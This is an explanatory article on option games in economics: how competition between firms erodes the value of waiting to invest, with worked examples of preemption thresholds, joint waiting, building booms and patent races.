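# Option games and preemption races: when competition destroys the value of waiting, and what restores it

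## What an option to wait is worth to a firm without rivals

Option games are mathematical models of rivals who must each decide when to take a costly, irreversible step whose payoff keeps changing. They combine real options analysis, a branch of finance that values the freedom to delay an investment, with game theory, which studies how people or firms act when the result for each depends on what the others choose. Economists have applied these models to property development, patent races and the adoption of new technology. In each case, a firm has reason to wait because the payoff is uncertain, but the presence of a competitor gives it a reason to act sooner.

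The value a competitor can destroy depends on how much waiting was worth without one, so the models begin with a firm that has no competitors.

### Why a firm would turn down a profitable project

Business schools teach that a firm should invest in a project if the cash it is expected to bring in, discounted to today's money, at least covers its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used an example to show how this rule fails when a firm cannot recover its outlay but can postpone it. A factory costs 800 and will make one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds now pays 800 for a factory worth 1,100 and gains 300. A firm that waits a year, and then builds only if the price has risen, has an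 expected gain of 386 in today's money.

Waiting costs the firm a little over 27, because it gives up the first year's sale and saves only some interest on the 800. But waiting also lets the firm avoid building if the factory turns out to be worth only 550. That happens half the time, and building would then lose 250, so avoiding the loss is worth nearly 114 today. The difference between this gain and the cost of delay is the extra 86. If the firm had to choose between building now and never building, it should still build now.

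Pindyck compared such an opportunity to a call option, a financial contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price but does not require it. Similarly, a firm that can wait may make an irreversible investment later, when it knows more, but does not have to. Investing now uses up this option, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost. The full cost of building the factory today is therefore 800 plus the option's value of 386, which is more than the 1,100 the factory is worth.

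Households face the same problem when they consider solar panels. They cannot recover the installation cost, and nobody knows what electricity will cost in ten years. Bauner and Crago (2015) simulated the decision with data from Massachusetts and found that a household should wait until the discounted benefits exceed the installation cost by 60%, so a homeowner who turns down panels with discounted benefits of 1.5 times their cost may well be right.

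### The threshold rule

To work out how long to wait, one needs a description of how the payoff moves. Most option games use geometric Brownian motion, in which demand Y changes over each short interval of time dt by

dY = μY dt + σY dω

The first term is steady growth at the rate μ, the drift. The second is a random shock, where dω is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and the volatility σ scales it. Because the shocks are proportional to Y, demand never falls below zero, and because each shock is independent of the last, past movements don't help predict the next one. With no drift and a volatility of 20% a year, expected demand at any future date equals today's level. The spread around that forecast is about 20% after one year and 40% after four.

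*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the classic solution for a lone firm. It opens with the example of a canal through the Everglades. The government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal, but it cannot reverse the ecological damage from building it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some positive margin. The question is how large that margin should be.

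An option that the firm has not yet used pays no income. Its whole return must therefore come from the expected growth in its value, and for a risk-neutral owner that return has to equal the discount rate r. When one writes this condition out with the calculus of random processes, the option's value takes the form AY^β, where A is a constant and β solves

½σ²β(β−1) + μβ − r = 0

This quadratic has one positive and one negative root. β is the positive one, because the negative root would make the option infinitely valuable as demand vanished. β is greater than 1 if r is greater than μ. If demand grew faster than the discount rate, the firm would always gain by waiting longer and would never invest. Higher volatility or faster growth lowers β, and a higher discount rate raises it. Waiting is worth more when β is lower.

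Two more conditions determine the threshold, the level of demand at which the firm stops waiting and invests. At that level, the value of the option must equal what the firm gets by investing. The two values must also meet without a kink, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Together, these conditions imply that the firm should invest when the present value of the project's profits reaches β/(β−1) times its cost.

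That multiple is above 1 whenever there is any uncertainty. By McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb, if the project's value has no drift and the variance of its yearly growth (σ²) equals the interest rate, the multiple is exactly 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

### The lone firm in numbers

Suppose only one firm can enter a market. Entry costs 100, and the firm then earns a profit of Y a year forever. Demand has no drift, volatility is 20% a year and the discount rate is 4%. These figures are invented for illustration, but Pindyck used the same volatility and interest rate in his base case, and McDonald and Siegel gave 20% as the annual standard deviation of stock-market returns.

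A perpetual profit of Y, discounted at 4%, is worth Y/0.04, or 25Y. The firm breaks even at a demand of 4, where 25Y equals the cost of 100. The equation for β becomes 0.02β(β−1) = 0.04, so β(β−1) = 2 and β = 2. The multiple is then 2/(2−1) = 2, so the firm should wait until 25Y reaches 200, at a demand of 8, even though the project is profitable once demand exceeds 4.

One can check this without stochastic calculus. Suppose demand is 4 today and the firm will invest when demand first reaches some higher level C. A higher C gives the firm a larger gain when it invests, but demand will take longer to reach C and may never do so. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the problem as this trade-off between a larger and a later net benefit. The expected discount factor for the first time demand reaches C is (4/C)^β, which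 here is (4/C)².

| Firm invests when demand reaches | Net gain on that day | Value today of 1 received on that day | Value today of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (at once) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.64 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 150 | 0.16 | 24.0 |
| 12 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

The best plan is to wait for 8. A firm that waits for 10 gives up only 4% of the option's value, but one that invests at 5 gives up more than a third.

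For any demand below 8, the option is worth 100 × (Y/8)², or 1.5625Y². At the break-even demand of 4, the option is worth 25, so a project with zero net present value is still worth a quarter of its cost to a firm that can delay investing. At a demand of 6, investing immediately would gain the firm 50, but the option is worth 56.25. At 8, immediate investment and the option are both worth 100, so the firm no longer has a reason to wait.

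A firm that waits for demand to reach 8 may never invest. If demand starts at 4 and has no drift, it has only an even chance of ever reaching that level. The firm accepts this because in most of the cases where it never invests, it would have regretted investing.

The threshold rises with volatility. At 10% volatility instead of 20%, the firm should invest at about 5.7, and at 30% it should wait until about 11. Greater uncertainty thus makes the opportunity more valuable and investment less likely. Pindyck saw this combination in the oil industry of the mid-1980s. As prices fell and became harder to predict, companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Lower prices alone could explain the cut in development, but hardly the higher bids. Drift matters as much as volatility. With the interest rate and variance both at 2%, McDonald and Siegel calculated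 that the multiple drops from 2 to 1.2 if the firm expects the project's value to shrink by 5% a year.

### What a rival changes

All of this assumes that the opportunity will still exist if the firm waits. A financial option belongs to its holder, and nobody else can use it up. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* that most real options lack this protection. For example, the option to open a shop on an attractive corner lasts only until a competitor opens one there. A firm with a rival therefore risks losing, if it delays, the chance to enter first and have the market to itself for a time.

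Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, listed three conditions for delay to have an option value: the future must be uncertain, the decision must be at least partly irreversible, and the firm must be able to put it off. Competition threatens the firm's ability to put the decision off. An oil lease also limits waiting, but it expires on a date that the holder knows in advance and cannot affect, whereas a rival may move at any time or never, and its timing may depend on what the firm does.

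Early attempts to allow for competition left out that dependence. Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, described models, the earliest from before the 1990s, in which rivals arrive exogenously and reduce the value of waiting either steadily or suddenly at a random date. McDonald and Siegel had already shown how to account for a sudden event that wipes out the opportunity, by adding its yearly probability to the discount rate in the equation for β. Suppose there is an 8% chance each year that someone takes the market before the lone firm enters, and that the firm is safe once inside. The equation becomes 0.02β(β−1) = 0.12, so β rises to 3, the multiple falls to 1.5 and the firm should invest at a demand of 6. At a demand of 4, its option is worth about 14.8 instead of 25.

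The calculation is useful, but the 8% is only an assumption. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues objected that such a model doesn't explain why the rival enters. If the rival is a similar firm looking at the same demand, it is making the same calculation and worrying about the first firm, so neither can settle on a threshold without estimating the other's.

In an option game, the leader is the firm that invests first, and the follower is the firm that may invest after it. In most of these models, the firms' choices determine which one leads. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Option games usually require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which the strategies remain best replies after every possible history. Suppose a firm threatens to enter at once, at any price, if its rival invests first. Once the rival has invested, carrying out the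 threat may only lose the firm money, and it would do better to wait for demand to grow. The rival can foresee this and ignore the threat. To rule out such empty threats, the analyst solves the game backwards, first working out when a follower would invest and then what leading is worth to a firm that expects that response.

### How the field arose

The two halves of the theory developed separately. Dias and Teixeira (2003), in *Continuous-Time Option Games*, traced the first half, real options, to the 1973 option-pricing papers by Black and Scholes and by Merton, and to Myers, who coined the term "real options" in 1977. The other half came from games of timing, especially Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 model, in which two firms race to be first to adopt a new technology but face no uncertainty.

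Frank Smets combined option theory and preemption games in a 1991 working paper that became part of his 1993 dissertation. He considered two firms in an international market that could each invest to raise their revenue. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook presented a simpler version, with firms that have yet to enter the market, which became the standard starting point. Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, applied the approach to property developers and proposed an explanation for building booms that occur while demand and property values are falling. Huisman and Kort (1999), in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, added uncertainty to Fudenberg and Tirole's model and compared the value of waiting with and without a rival. They found that a race lowers this value, but that it is the same for two firms that end up investing jointly as for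 a monopolist.

The standard model that resulted is narrow. In *Real Options Game Models*, Azevedo and Paxson (2010) described it as two firms competing for a single project, where each firm pays a fixed cost and may invest only once. They reported that researchers generally felt the models still treated competition rather crudely.

### The analyst's questions, in order

Weeds opened with an exchange at a conference. After a consultant praised the value of waiting, a delegate from a telecoms company remarked that the same consultancy had told his firm a month earlier to move fast and seize the market. The reply was, in effect, an admission that real options do not apply everywhere. Either piece of advice can be right, and Weeds suggested a sequence of questions for deciding which. The longer sequence below is for an analyst who has already established that waiting would be valuable to a lone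 firm.

1. Who would move first, and at what level of demand? The answer shows how far below the lone firm's threshold a race would pull the first investment.
2. Can the rivals wait together without an agreement? If each expects the other to respond at once, neither may have anything to gain from going early.
3. How many rivals are there? Two firms can watch each other in a way that twenty cannot.
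4. How unequal are they? A firm with a large enough advantage may have little to fear from a slower competitor.
5. Does it pay to be second? A firm that can learn from another's mistakes may want its rival to go first.
6. Who bears the losses if the step goes wrong? The lone firm in the example risks only its own 100, and the case for waiting changes when one firm's move can also damage its rivals.

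## Computing when the threat of a rival forces the first move

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out who moves first, and when, in a case without uncertainty. Two firms can each adopt a new technology whose price keeps falling, so both would like to wait. But each also wants to adopt first, because the first adopter has the advantage to itself until the other firm adopts. The second firm can then expect only a shared market, so it waits until the price has fallen much further.

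In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2016) plotted this model for a technology that costs 1 at the start and gets about 8% cheaper each year. A firm earns 0.03 a year while it alone has the technology and 0.012 once both have it, and the discount rate is 2%. These figures imply that a firm without a rival would adopt after 15 years, at a price of 0.30. With a rival, the first adoption comes after about 7 years, at a price of 0.56, and the second after 26 years, at 0.12.

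Firms bring the first adoption date forward by undercutting each other. If one firm plans to adopt in year 15, the other does better to adopt shortly before. The first firm can foresee this and would rather adopt even earlier. The undercutting stops once being first is worth no more than being second. In Steg's example, both positions are then worth 0.28 in today's money, whereas a firm that could count on leading in year 15 would have 0.36. Fudenberg and Tirole used the term rent equalization for the way racing lowers the leader's value to the follower's. They proved this result for two firms and showed that it does not generally hold for more. They also found that firms with little to gain from going first may instead adopt together at a late date.

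The firms race only because they can change their plans. In Reinganum's earlier model (1981), each firm commits at the start to an adoption date, and Steg pointed out that preemption does not occur there. If one firm will adopt in year 15 whatever happens, its rival gains nothing by adopting in year 14, since the two would share the market a year later. Preemption is profitable when an early, irreversible move leads the other firm to stay out longer.

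### Solving the game from the follower's side

When demand is uncertain, firms decide when to enter based on the level of demand rather than the date. Suppose the lone firm from the earlier example now has a rival. Entry still costs 100 and β is still 2. A firm earns Y a year while it is alone in the market and 0.5Y a year once both have entered.

The follower's problem comes first because it is the easier one. Nobody can preempt a firm that is already second, so the follower behaves like a lone firm with half the profit. A perpetual profit of 0.5Y is worth 12.5Y. With β at 2, the follower waits until this is twice the entry cost, which happens at a demand of 16, and it then gains 100. A payment of 1 on the day when demand first reaches 16 is worth (Y/16)² today. For any demand below 16, the follower's position is therefore worth

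F = 100 × (Y/16)² = 0.390625Y²

The leader pays 100 and would have profits worth 25Y if it stayed alone for ever. When demand reaches 16, however, the follower enters and takes half of the leader's profit, a loss worth 200 on that day. So

L = 25Y − 100 − 200 × (Y/16)² = 25Y − 100 − 0.78125Y²

These are the general formulas of Huisman and colleagues with the example's numbers put in. At a demand of 5, leading is worth 5.5 and following 9.8, so each firm would rather be second. At 6, leading is worth 21.9 and following 14.1. The two values are equal when 25Y − 100 = 1.171875Y², which has the solutions 5.33 and 16. The lower solution is the preemption threshold.

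A lone firm would enter when demand reaches 8. If one of two rivals planned to do the same, leading would be worth 50 and following only 25, so the other would enter first, at 7.9. The same reasoning applies at 7.9 and at every level down to 5.33, where leading and following are both worth 11.1. One firm enters there, and the other waits until demand reaches 16. The first entry thus comes at a demand one third lower than it would without a rival.

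Even in a race, firms wait longer than the textbook rule of investing as soon as a project breaks even. A leader who allows for the follower's later entry breaks even at about 4.7, but no firm moves that early, because following also has value and a firm will not try to lead until leading is worth at least as much. How far the preemption threshold falls below 8 depends on how much the second entry cuts profits. If two firms earned only 0.25Y each, the follower would wait until 32, the leader would be alone for longer, and the preemption threshold would fall to about 4.6.

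### Where the lost value goes

Suppose demand is 4 today. The table compares the lone firm with two firms that race, and with two firms when one has an undisputed right to go first.

| Who holds the opportunity | First entry at | Leader's value | Follower's value | Total | Share of the lone firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8 | 25 | none | 25 | 100% |
| Two firms, one with the right to lead | 8 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 75% |
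| Two firms that race | 5.33 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 50% |

The percentages are the same for any starting demand below 5.33.

The first quarter of the value is lost even if neither firm hurries to enter. The two firms together earn Y, the same as one firm would, but they pay the entry cost twice. The second payment of 100, made when demand reaches 16, has a present value of 6.25.

Entering early destroys the second quarter of the value. If we ignore the second entry, opening the market at 8 produces a gain of 100, worth 25 today. Opening it at 5.33 produces a gain of 33.3, which arrives sooner and is worth 18.75 today. The leader bears this whole loss. The follower's position is worth 6.25 in both cases, so a firm certain to come second would not care how early its rival entered.

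Huisman and colleagues observed that if the two firms made a binding agreement on who leads, they would have no reason to race, and the leader would wait for the threshold that suits it best, which is 8 in the example. They doubted that firms could reach such an agreement. Neither would accept the follower's role without compensation, a payment for staying out may be illegal, and a leader that has already invested no longer has any reason to pay. The follower can foresee this and joins the race.

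These sums include only the firms' profits. Customers get the product earlier when firms race. In a model of firms improving existing products, Huisman and colleagues found that this benefit can outweigh the firms' losses if the investment is cheap.

### When the opportunity opens suddenly

If demand climbs gradually to 5.33, both firms have time to prepare, but a regulator might open a market when demand is already 8. Leading is then worth 50 and following 25. If both firms enter at once, each pays 100 for profits worth 100 and gains nothing. Each firm would like to enter if the other holds back, but because they are identical, there is no obvious reason for one rather than the other to give way.

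Huisman and colleagues treated this as a game played in rounds that take no time. In each round, a firm enters with some probability α, and if neither enters, they play again. In equilibrium, α has to make the rival indifferent between entering and holding back. A rival that enters gets M, the value of joint entry, with probability α, and L otherwise. A rival that holds back ends up with F. Setting the two equal gives

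α = (L − F)/(L − M)

At a demand of 8, each firm enters in a given round with probability (50 − 25)/(50 − 0), or ½. Both firms therefore enter with probability ¼, exactly one enters with probability ½, and neither enters with probability ¼, in which case they play again. When the game ends, the probability is 1/3 that both have entered by mistake and 1/3 for each firm that it leads alone. A firm's expected value is (50 + 25 + 0)/3 = 25, the same as the follower's value, so rents are equal here too.

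| Demand when the market opens | Leading | Following | Both at once, each | Chance that a firm moves in a round | Chance that both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 | −33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 14.1 | −25 | 1/6 | 9% |
| 8 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 12 | 87.5 | 56.3 | 50 | 5/6 | 71% |

At higher demand, both firms are more likely to mistakenly enter at once, but they lose less when they do. If the market opens with demand at 6, joint entry is rare, but when it happens, each firm's project is worth 25 less than it cost. If demand rises to 5.33 from below, the chance of joint entry is zero, and each firm is equally likely to lead. Huisman and colleagues calculated a 28% chance of joint entry in their own example, which has growing demand and lower volatility.

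Many earlier papers avoided the problem. Smets, Dixit and Pindyck, and Grenadier all assumed that if both firms try to move at once, one becomes the leader as if by a coin toss. At a demand of 8, each firm would then expect 37.5 instead of 25. Huisman and colleagues objected that someone has to toss the coin. They accepted that the assumption suits some settings, and cited Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube's example of two firms that plan to announce a product at the same computer fair. If one press conference comes first, the other firm can hear the news and postpone its launch. But if the conferences run in parallel, both firms may commit before either learns of the other's plan.

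A result by Harsanyi, which Huisman and colleagues cited, weakens another objection, that managers don't choose investments at random. Suppose each firm's gain from leading differs slightly from the published figure, by an amount only that firm knows. Each firm then follows a definite rule and invests if its own gain is large enough, but the decision looks random to its rival, which cannot see that gain.

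### Uncertainty still delays entry

A race weakens the case for waiting, but greater uncertainty still raises the level of demand at which the first firm moves. In the next table, only the volatility in the example changes. At a volatility of 32.7%, β is 1.5.

| Volatility | Lone firm enters at | First of two racing firms enters at | Follower enters at | Racing firms' share of the lone firm's value |
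|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 19% |
| 20% | 8 | 5.3 | 16 | 50% |
| 32.7% | 12 | 7.5 | 24 | 71% |

Without any uncertainty, the lone firm and the leader would both enter at 4. Higher volatility makes the follower wait longer, which gives the leader more time alone and a stronger reason to move early. But it also makes the follower's option more valuable, so a firm loses less by entering second. The second effect is stronger in this example, so the preemption threshold rises from 4.3 to 7.5.

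The last column shows that a race destroys the largest share of the value when uncertainty is low. At 10% volatility, the option to wait is worth relatively little, and two racing firms lose four fifths of that. The option is worth much more at 32.7%, and the firms keep most of its value because even the one that invests second holds a good option.

### Why continuous time needs special strategies

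The leader enters at 5.33 only because its rival would otherwise enter a moment later. This threat is easy to define in a game with separate periods, where a firm that does not enter today will find that its rival enters tomorrow. It is harder to define in continuous time, which option games usually use, because there is no next moment. If the rival plans to enter at 5.34, the leader can safely wait until 5.335. If both firms plan to enter at exactly 5.33, they enter together and each loses 33.

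Choosing a date at random does not solve the problem either. Steg (2018), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, explained that a strategy must let a player rule out that everyone waits for any length of time, without making it certain that all move at once. An ordinary probability distribution over dates cannot do both. Spreading the probability over an interval leaves time in which nobody moves, while putting it all on one instant makes both firms certain to move at once if the other firm does the same.

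Fudenberg and Tirole addressed this by taking a game with separate periods and making the periods shorter and shorter. In the limit, a strategy consists of the usual distribution over dates and α, the probability of moving in each instantaneous round once the race has begun. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort extended this approach to random demand in 2002, and the calculation for the market that opens at 8 uses their method.

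Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, gave this approach a more general foundation. They dropped Fudenberg and Tirole's requirement that α change smoothly over time, which is too restrictive when random shocks drive the payoffs. They also removed Thijssen, Huisman and Kort's restriction on which pairs of strategies the two firms could choose jointly. Each firm instead chooses freely from its own strategies, and the resulting pair determines the outcome.

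Riedel and Steg also changed the starting points of subgames, from which strategies must still be best replies. They used stopping times instead of calendar dates, because the chance that demand first reaches 5.33 at any exact date is zero. A stopping time is a moment that a firm can recognize when it arrives, such as the first time demand reaches 5.33, even though nobody can predict its date.

With these tools, they proved that a market-entry game like the one in the example has a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the expected form. Both firms wait below the preemption threshold. Between the preemption threshold and the follower's threshold, the firms play the instantaneous rounds with α = (L − F)/(L − M). Above the follower's threshold, both enter immediately. Each firm's expected payoff is the follower's value.

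Steg's paper on symmetric equilibria sets a limit on what the firms could gain by randomizing differently or by watching a public signal together. The limit applies to equilibria in which the two players have equal prospects at every point, in games where moving at the same time is never better than leading or following. The players can then never expect more than they would get by choosing the best time to collect the smaller of L and F. In the example, this maximum is exactly the follower's value. A coin toss that makes one firm the leader avoids the limit only because the firms' prospects are unequal after the toss.

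Demand in these models moves without jumps. If conditions can change suddenly, a firm may invest before any race has begun. Riedel and Steg constructed a game in which one firm has better technology than its rival, but the rival may catch up at any moment. Until it does, waiting raises the value of moving first. With a discount rate of 4% and a 10% yearly rate of catching up, investing today is worth 2.114 to the firm that is ahead by their formulas, and investing in a year is worth 2.125 in today's money. But if the rival catches up first, the race that follows leaves the firm with at most 1.29. Waiting a year therefore gains about 0.01 but carries a nearly 10% risk of losing at least 0.8. In every equilibrium of this game, one of the firms invests before the rival catches up.

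### What earlier papers left out

Riedel and Steg found that several well-known papers, by Weeds, by Pawlina and Kort, and by Mason and Weeds, described plausible outcomes without strategies that would produce them. In these papers, one firm invests at the preemption threshold and the other at the follower's threshold. This is fine as a description of what happens but fails as a pair of plans, because if the second firm planned to stay out until demand reached 16, the first could wait for 8. The first firm has a reason to invest earlier only if the second is ready to enter just above 5.33 when the first has not.

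Steg added a second objection in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*. Many papers correctly conclude that a firm waits at low demand, but their reason, that following is worth more than leading, is not enough. At a demand of 5, following is worth 9.8 and leading 5.5, but a firm can follow only if its rival leads, and at 5 the rival is waiting too. A complete argument has to show what the firm gets by waiting. In the example, it can expect 11.1 when demand reaches 5.33, and this prospect is worth 9.8 at a demand of 5.

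The third gap changes what the models predict. Pawlina and Kort studied two firms that already sell in a market and can each pay to improve their product, one at a lower cost than the other. They considered only cases in which demand starts low and rises to the preemption threshold. Steg considered demand that starts above the range in which both firms want to lead. The lower-cost firm can then wait, since its rival would rather follow. It may want to wait for still higher demand, because investing means giving up its present profits. But if demand falls into the range where both want to lead, a race begins. To avoid this race, the lower-cost firm may invest at a much lower demand than it would without the threat. If it keeps waiting, a drop in demand can trigger the investment. Neither can happen in a model where demand only grows, so the analogy with Fudenberg and Tirole's falling price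 fails.

This finding also limits Grenadier's explanation of building booms in falling markets. In his model, two owners each have an old building they can replace, and the first new building reduces the rent on the other owner's old one. Steg showed that a fall in demand can trigger a rush to build only if this reduction is large enough. Otherwise, both owners would already have built when demand was higher.

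None of this changes the 5.33 in the example. Steg proved that when firms earn nothing before they enter, and so have no profits to lose to a rival's entry, they cannot avoid preemption and the equilibrium is unique.

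## Checking whether rivals can wait together without an agreement

When both firms already sell in a market, they may both do better to delay improving their products. The first to upgrade takes customers from its rival, which gives the rival a stronger reason to upgrade too. If the rival follows soon enough, the first firm's lead is too short to be worth the cost. Waiting together is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by moving early, and the firms then need no contract. Papers on option games call this joint or simultaneous investment, or tacit collusion.

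### When a lead is too short to pay for itself

Suppose two firms each earn Y a year now, and upgrading costs a firm 100. If only one firm has upgraded, it earns 2.25Y a year and its rival earns 0.5Y. Once both have upgraded, each earns 1.5Y. Volatility is still 20% and the discount rate 4%, so β is 2.

If the firms upgrade together, each gains 0.5Y a year, which is worth 12.5Y. They should wait until that value is twice the cost, which happens when demand reaches 16. A firm left behind gains more from upgrading, because its profit rises from 0.5Y to 1.5Y, so it upgrades when demand reaches 8. The best time to upgrade first is when demand reaches 6.4. The rival then catches up after demand rises by only a quarter, whereas in the entry example demand had to double after a leader entered at 8.

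When demand is 6.4, a firm that upgraded and never faced a reply from its rival would be worth 260 after paying for the upgrade. The expected reply lowers this to 164. If both firms instead wait until demand reaches 16, each is worth 176, so neither gains by upgrading first. The table gives the same comparison at other levels of demand and for a market in which a sole upgrader earns 3Y. All values include the firm's present profits.

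| Demand | Both wait for 16 | Going first, if a sole upgrader earns 2.25Y | Going first, if a sole upgrader earns 3Y | Being left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 84 | 56 | 92 | 56 |
| 4 | 106 | 88 | 125 | 75 |
| 6.4 | 176 | 164 | 188 | 144 |
| 8 | 225 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At 3Y the lead is just as short but more profitable, and joint waiting breaks down.

### The test for β = 2

To find the dividing line, write a firm's yearly profit as Y times a number D with two digits. The first digit is 1 if the firm itself has upgraded and 0 if not, and the second does the same for its rival. In the example, D00 is 1, D01 is 0.5, D11 is 1.5 and D10 is 2.25. With an upgrade cost of 100 and a discount rate of 4%, the value of waiting together minus the value of going first is

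100 − 25(D10 − D00)Y + (25/16)[(D11 − D00)² + 2(D11 − D01)(D10 − D11)]Y²

A firm that waits keeps the 100 and gives up the extra profit of a sole upgrader, which accounts for the first two terms. The third adds the value of the later joint upgrade and the loss that a leader would suffer when its rival caught up. Joint waiting is an equilibrium if the whole expression is never negative, and for a quadratic of this kind that requires

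(D10 − D00)² ≤ (D11 − D00)² + 2(D11 − D01)(D10 − D11)

Since D10 − D00 is the sum of D10 − D11 and D11 − D00, most of this cancels, and what remains is

D10 − D11 ≤ 2(D00 − D01)

The left side is what a firm gains from being ahead of its rival rather than level with it. The right side is twice what a firm loses when its rival upgrades and it does not. In the example, the laggard loses 0.5, so a sole upgrader can earn at most 2.5Y for the inequality to hold.

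The laggard's loss helps the firms wait because it makes the laggard reply quickly. In the entry example, both firms earn nothing until they enter, so the right side is zero. The left side is 0.5, so the test fails, which agrees with Steg's proof that such firms cannot avoid preemption.

The test also covers upgrades that only move customers from one firm to the other, so that D11 equals D00. If the firms wait together in this case, neither ever upgrades. But Steg pointed out that they may also upgrade together at some level of demand, each only because the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

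### What volatility and cost change

For other values of β, the condition follows from a formula that Huisman and colleagues gave for firms with different costs. If the costs are equal, joint waiting is an equilibrium when

v^β − 1 ≤ βw^(β−1)(v − 1)

where v = (D10 − D00)/(D11 − D00) and w = (D11 − D01)/(D11 − D00). Setting β at 2 gives the simpler test again. Higher volatility lowers β and makes the condition easier to meet. In the example, a sole upgrader may earn up to about 2.4Y at 10% volatility, 2.5Y at 20% and 2.55Y at 32.7%.

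Volatility decides the outcome only if a sole upgrader would earn between 2Y and about 2.6Y. If it would earn 2Y or less, the firms can wait together at any volatility, and if it would earn more than about 2.6Y, they race at any volatility. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* describes the same three scenarios, one with a race, one with joint investment, and one in which firms race when uncertainty is low but do best to invest jointly when it is high. An analyst should therefore find out how much a sole upgrader would earn before considering volatility.

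The cost of the upgrade does not appear in the condition because, when profits are proportional to demand, a higher cost raises every threshold in proportion. Pawlina and Kort (2003), in *Strategic Capital Budgeting*, studied two firms that can each replace a plant with one that produces more cheaply, in a market where profits are not proportional to demand. They found that the firms race if the replacement cost is below a critical level, and replace their plants late and together if it is above that level. One reason follows from their profit formulas. A firm's gain from being the only one to have replaced its plant exceeds its rival's loss from being behind by a fixed amount. That amount matters less in a bigger market, and firms put off an expensive replacement until the market is bigger.

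A subsidy or a cheaper technology can therefore turn joint waiting into a race, speeding up investment far more than you would predict from a lone firm's threshold. Pawlina and Kort illustrated how an authority might cause this switch with the German telecoms regulator's decision to let six holders of third-generation mobile licences share the cost of building networks.

### The race remains an equilibrium

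A race can still happen in a market that passes the test. If a sole upgrader earns 2.25Y and each firm expects the other to upgrade as soon as leading is worth as much as following, the first upgrade comes when demand reaches 3.2. Each firm is then worth 56, compared with 84 if both wait until demand reaches 16.

The race even leaves the firms worse off than if nobody had invented the upgrade. At a demand of 3.2, present profits alone are worth 80. The firm that moves first pays 100 for extra profits that would be worth 100 if they lasted for ever, but it expects to lose 24 of that when its rival catches up. It moves anyway because staying behind would cost it just as much. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* noted that in a race, a firm may be right to make an investment whose net present value is negative.

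There are many equilibria between these two outcomes, because the firms could settle on any common threshold from about 8.6 to 16 and neither would gain by going first. Both prefer 16, but a firm that expects its rival to upgrade at 10 will also upgrade at 10.

### Building booms in falling markets

Grenadier's model, in which two owners can each replace an old building, shows what can happen when firms wait at high demand but expect a race at low demand. The example below leaves out the model's construction time because Steg showed that it only lowers the present value of the new rents.

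Suppose two owners each have an old building that earns 12 a year and would cost 100 to replace. A new building earns Y, the level of demand, while it is the only one, and 0.5Y once there are two. When one owner rebuilds, the rent on the other's old building falls from 12 to 3. The second owner then gives up little by rebuilding, and does so when Y reaches 28. If the owners rebuild together, each gives up 12, and they would prefer to wait until Y reaches 64.

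At a demand of 30, neither owner has a reason to build, because the other would follow at once and each would then earn 11 a year (15 from the new building minus 4 for the cost of the money) instead of 12 from the old one. If demand falls to just below 28, the other owner would no longer follow at once, so the first to build could have the only new building for a while. Each therefore tries to be first, and both almost certainly build at the same moment. Each then owns a building worth 250 after construction costs, having given up an old rent worth 300. A burst of construction in a declining market can therefore occur even if developers haven't misjudged demand.

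With these numbers, a fall in demand can set off the rush only if the first new building takes away more than two thirds of the rent on the old one. Steg added that a loss this large may also be enough to support joint waiting, and in this example it is. If each owner expected the other to wait until demand reached 64, each would be worth about 377 when demand fell to 28, and neither would build. Grenadier's explanation of a boom therefore requires the owners to expect a race even though an equilibrium that is better for both is available.

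### Holding back from a patent race

Firms with no current profits can also wait together if a rival's move threatens something else they own. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers two laboratories that can each pay a fixed cost to start looking for the same invention. The value of the patent changes randomly. Once a laboratory has started, it has a constant chance of success per year, and the first to succeed gets the patent, leaving the other with nothing.

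An idle laboratory in this model earns nothing, but it holds the option to start. While both laboratories are idle, neither can lose the prize to the other. Once one starts, the other becomes the follower and could lose the prize at any time, so it must add this risk to its discount rate. That makes waiting less attractive, so the leader gets a head start but also causes the follower to enter sooner.

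Suppose research costs 100, each active laboratory has a 10% chance of success a year, and the discount rate is 4%. At a volatility of 20%, the firms race, and the first starts when the patent is worth about 156, while a lone laboratory would wait until it was worth 280. At a volatility of 50%, the firms can wait together until the patent is worth about 1,180, compared with about 690 for a lone laboratory. Each holds back because its rival would respond by starting research too. The rival would do so once its expected winnings were 2.5 times the cost, compared with 4.9 times if there were no risk of the leader winning the patent first.

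Weeds compared the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the finish. No runner wants to sprint early, because the others will join in. In her numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely as the yearly chance of success falls. If success comes almost at once, the firm that invests first will almost certainly succeed first, so the firms invest as soon as they break even.

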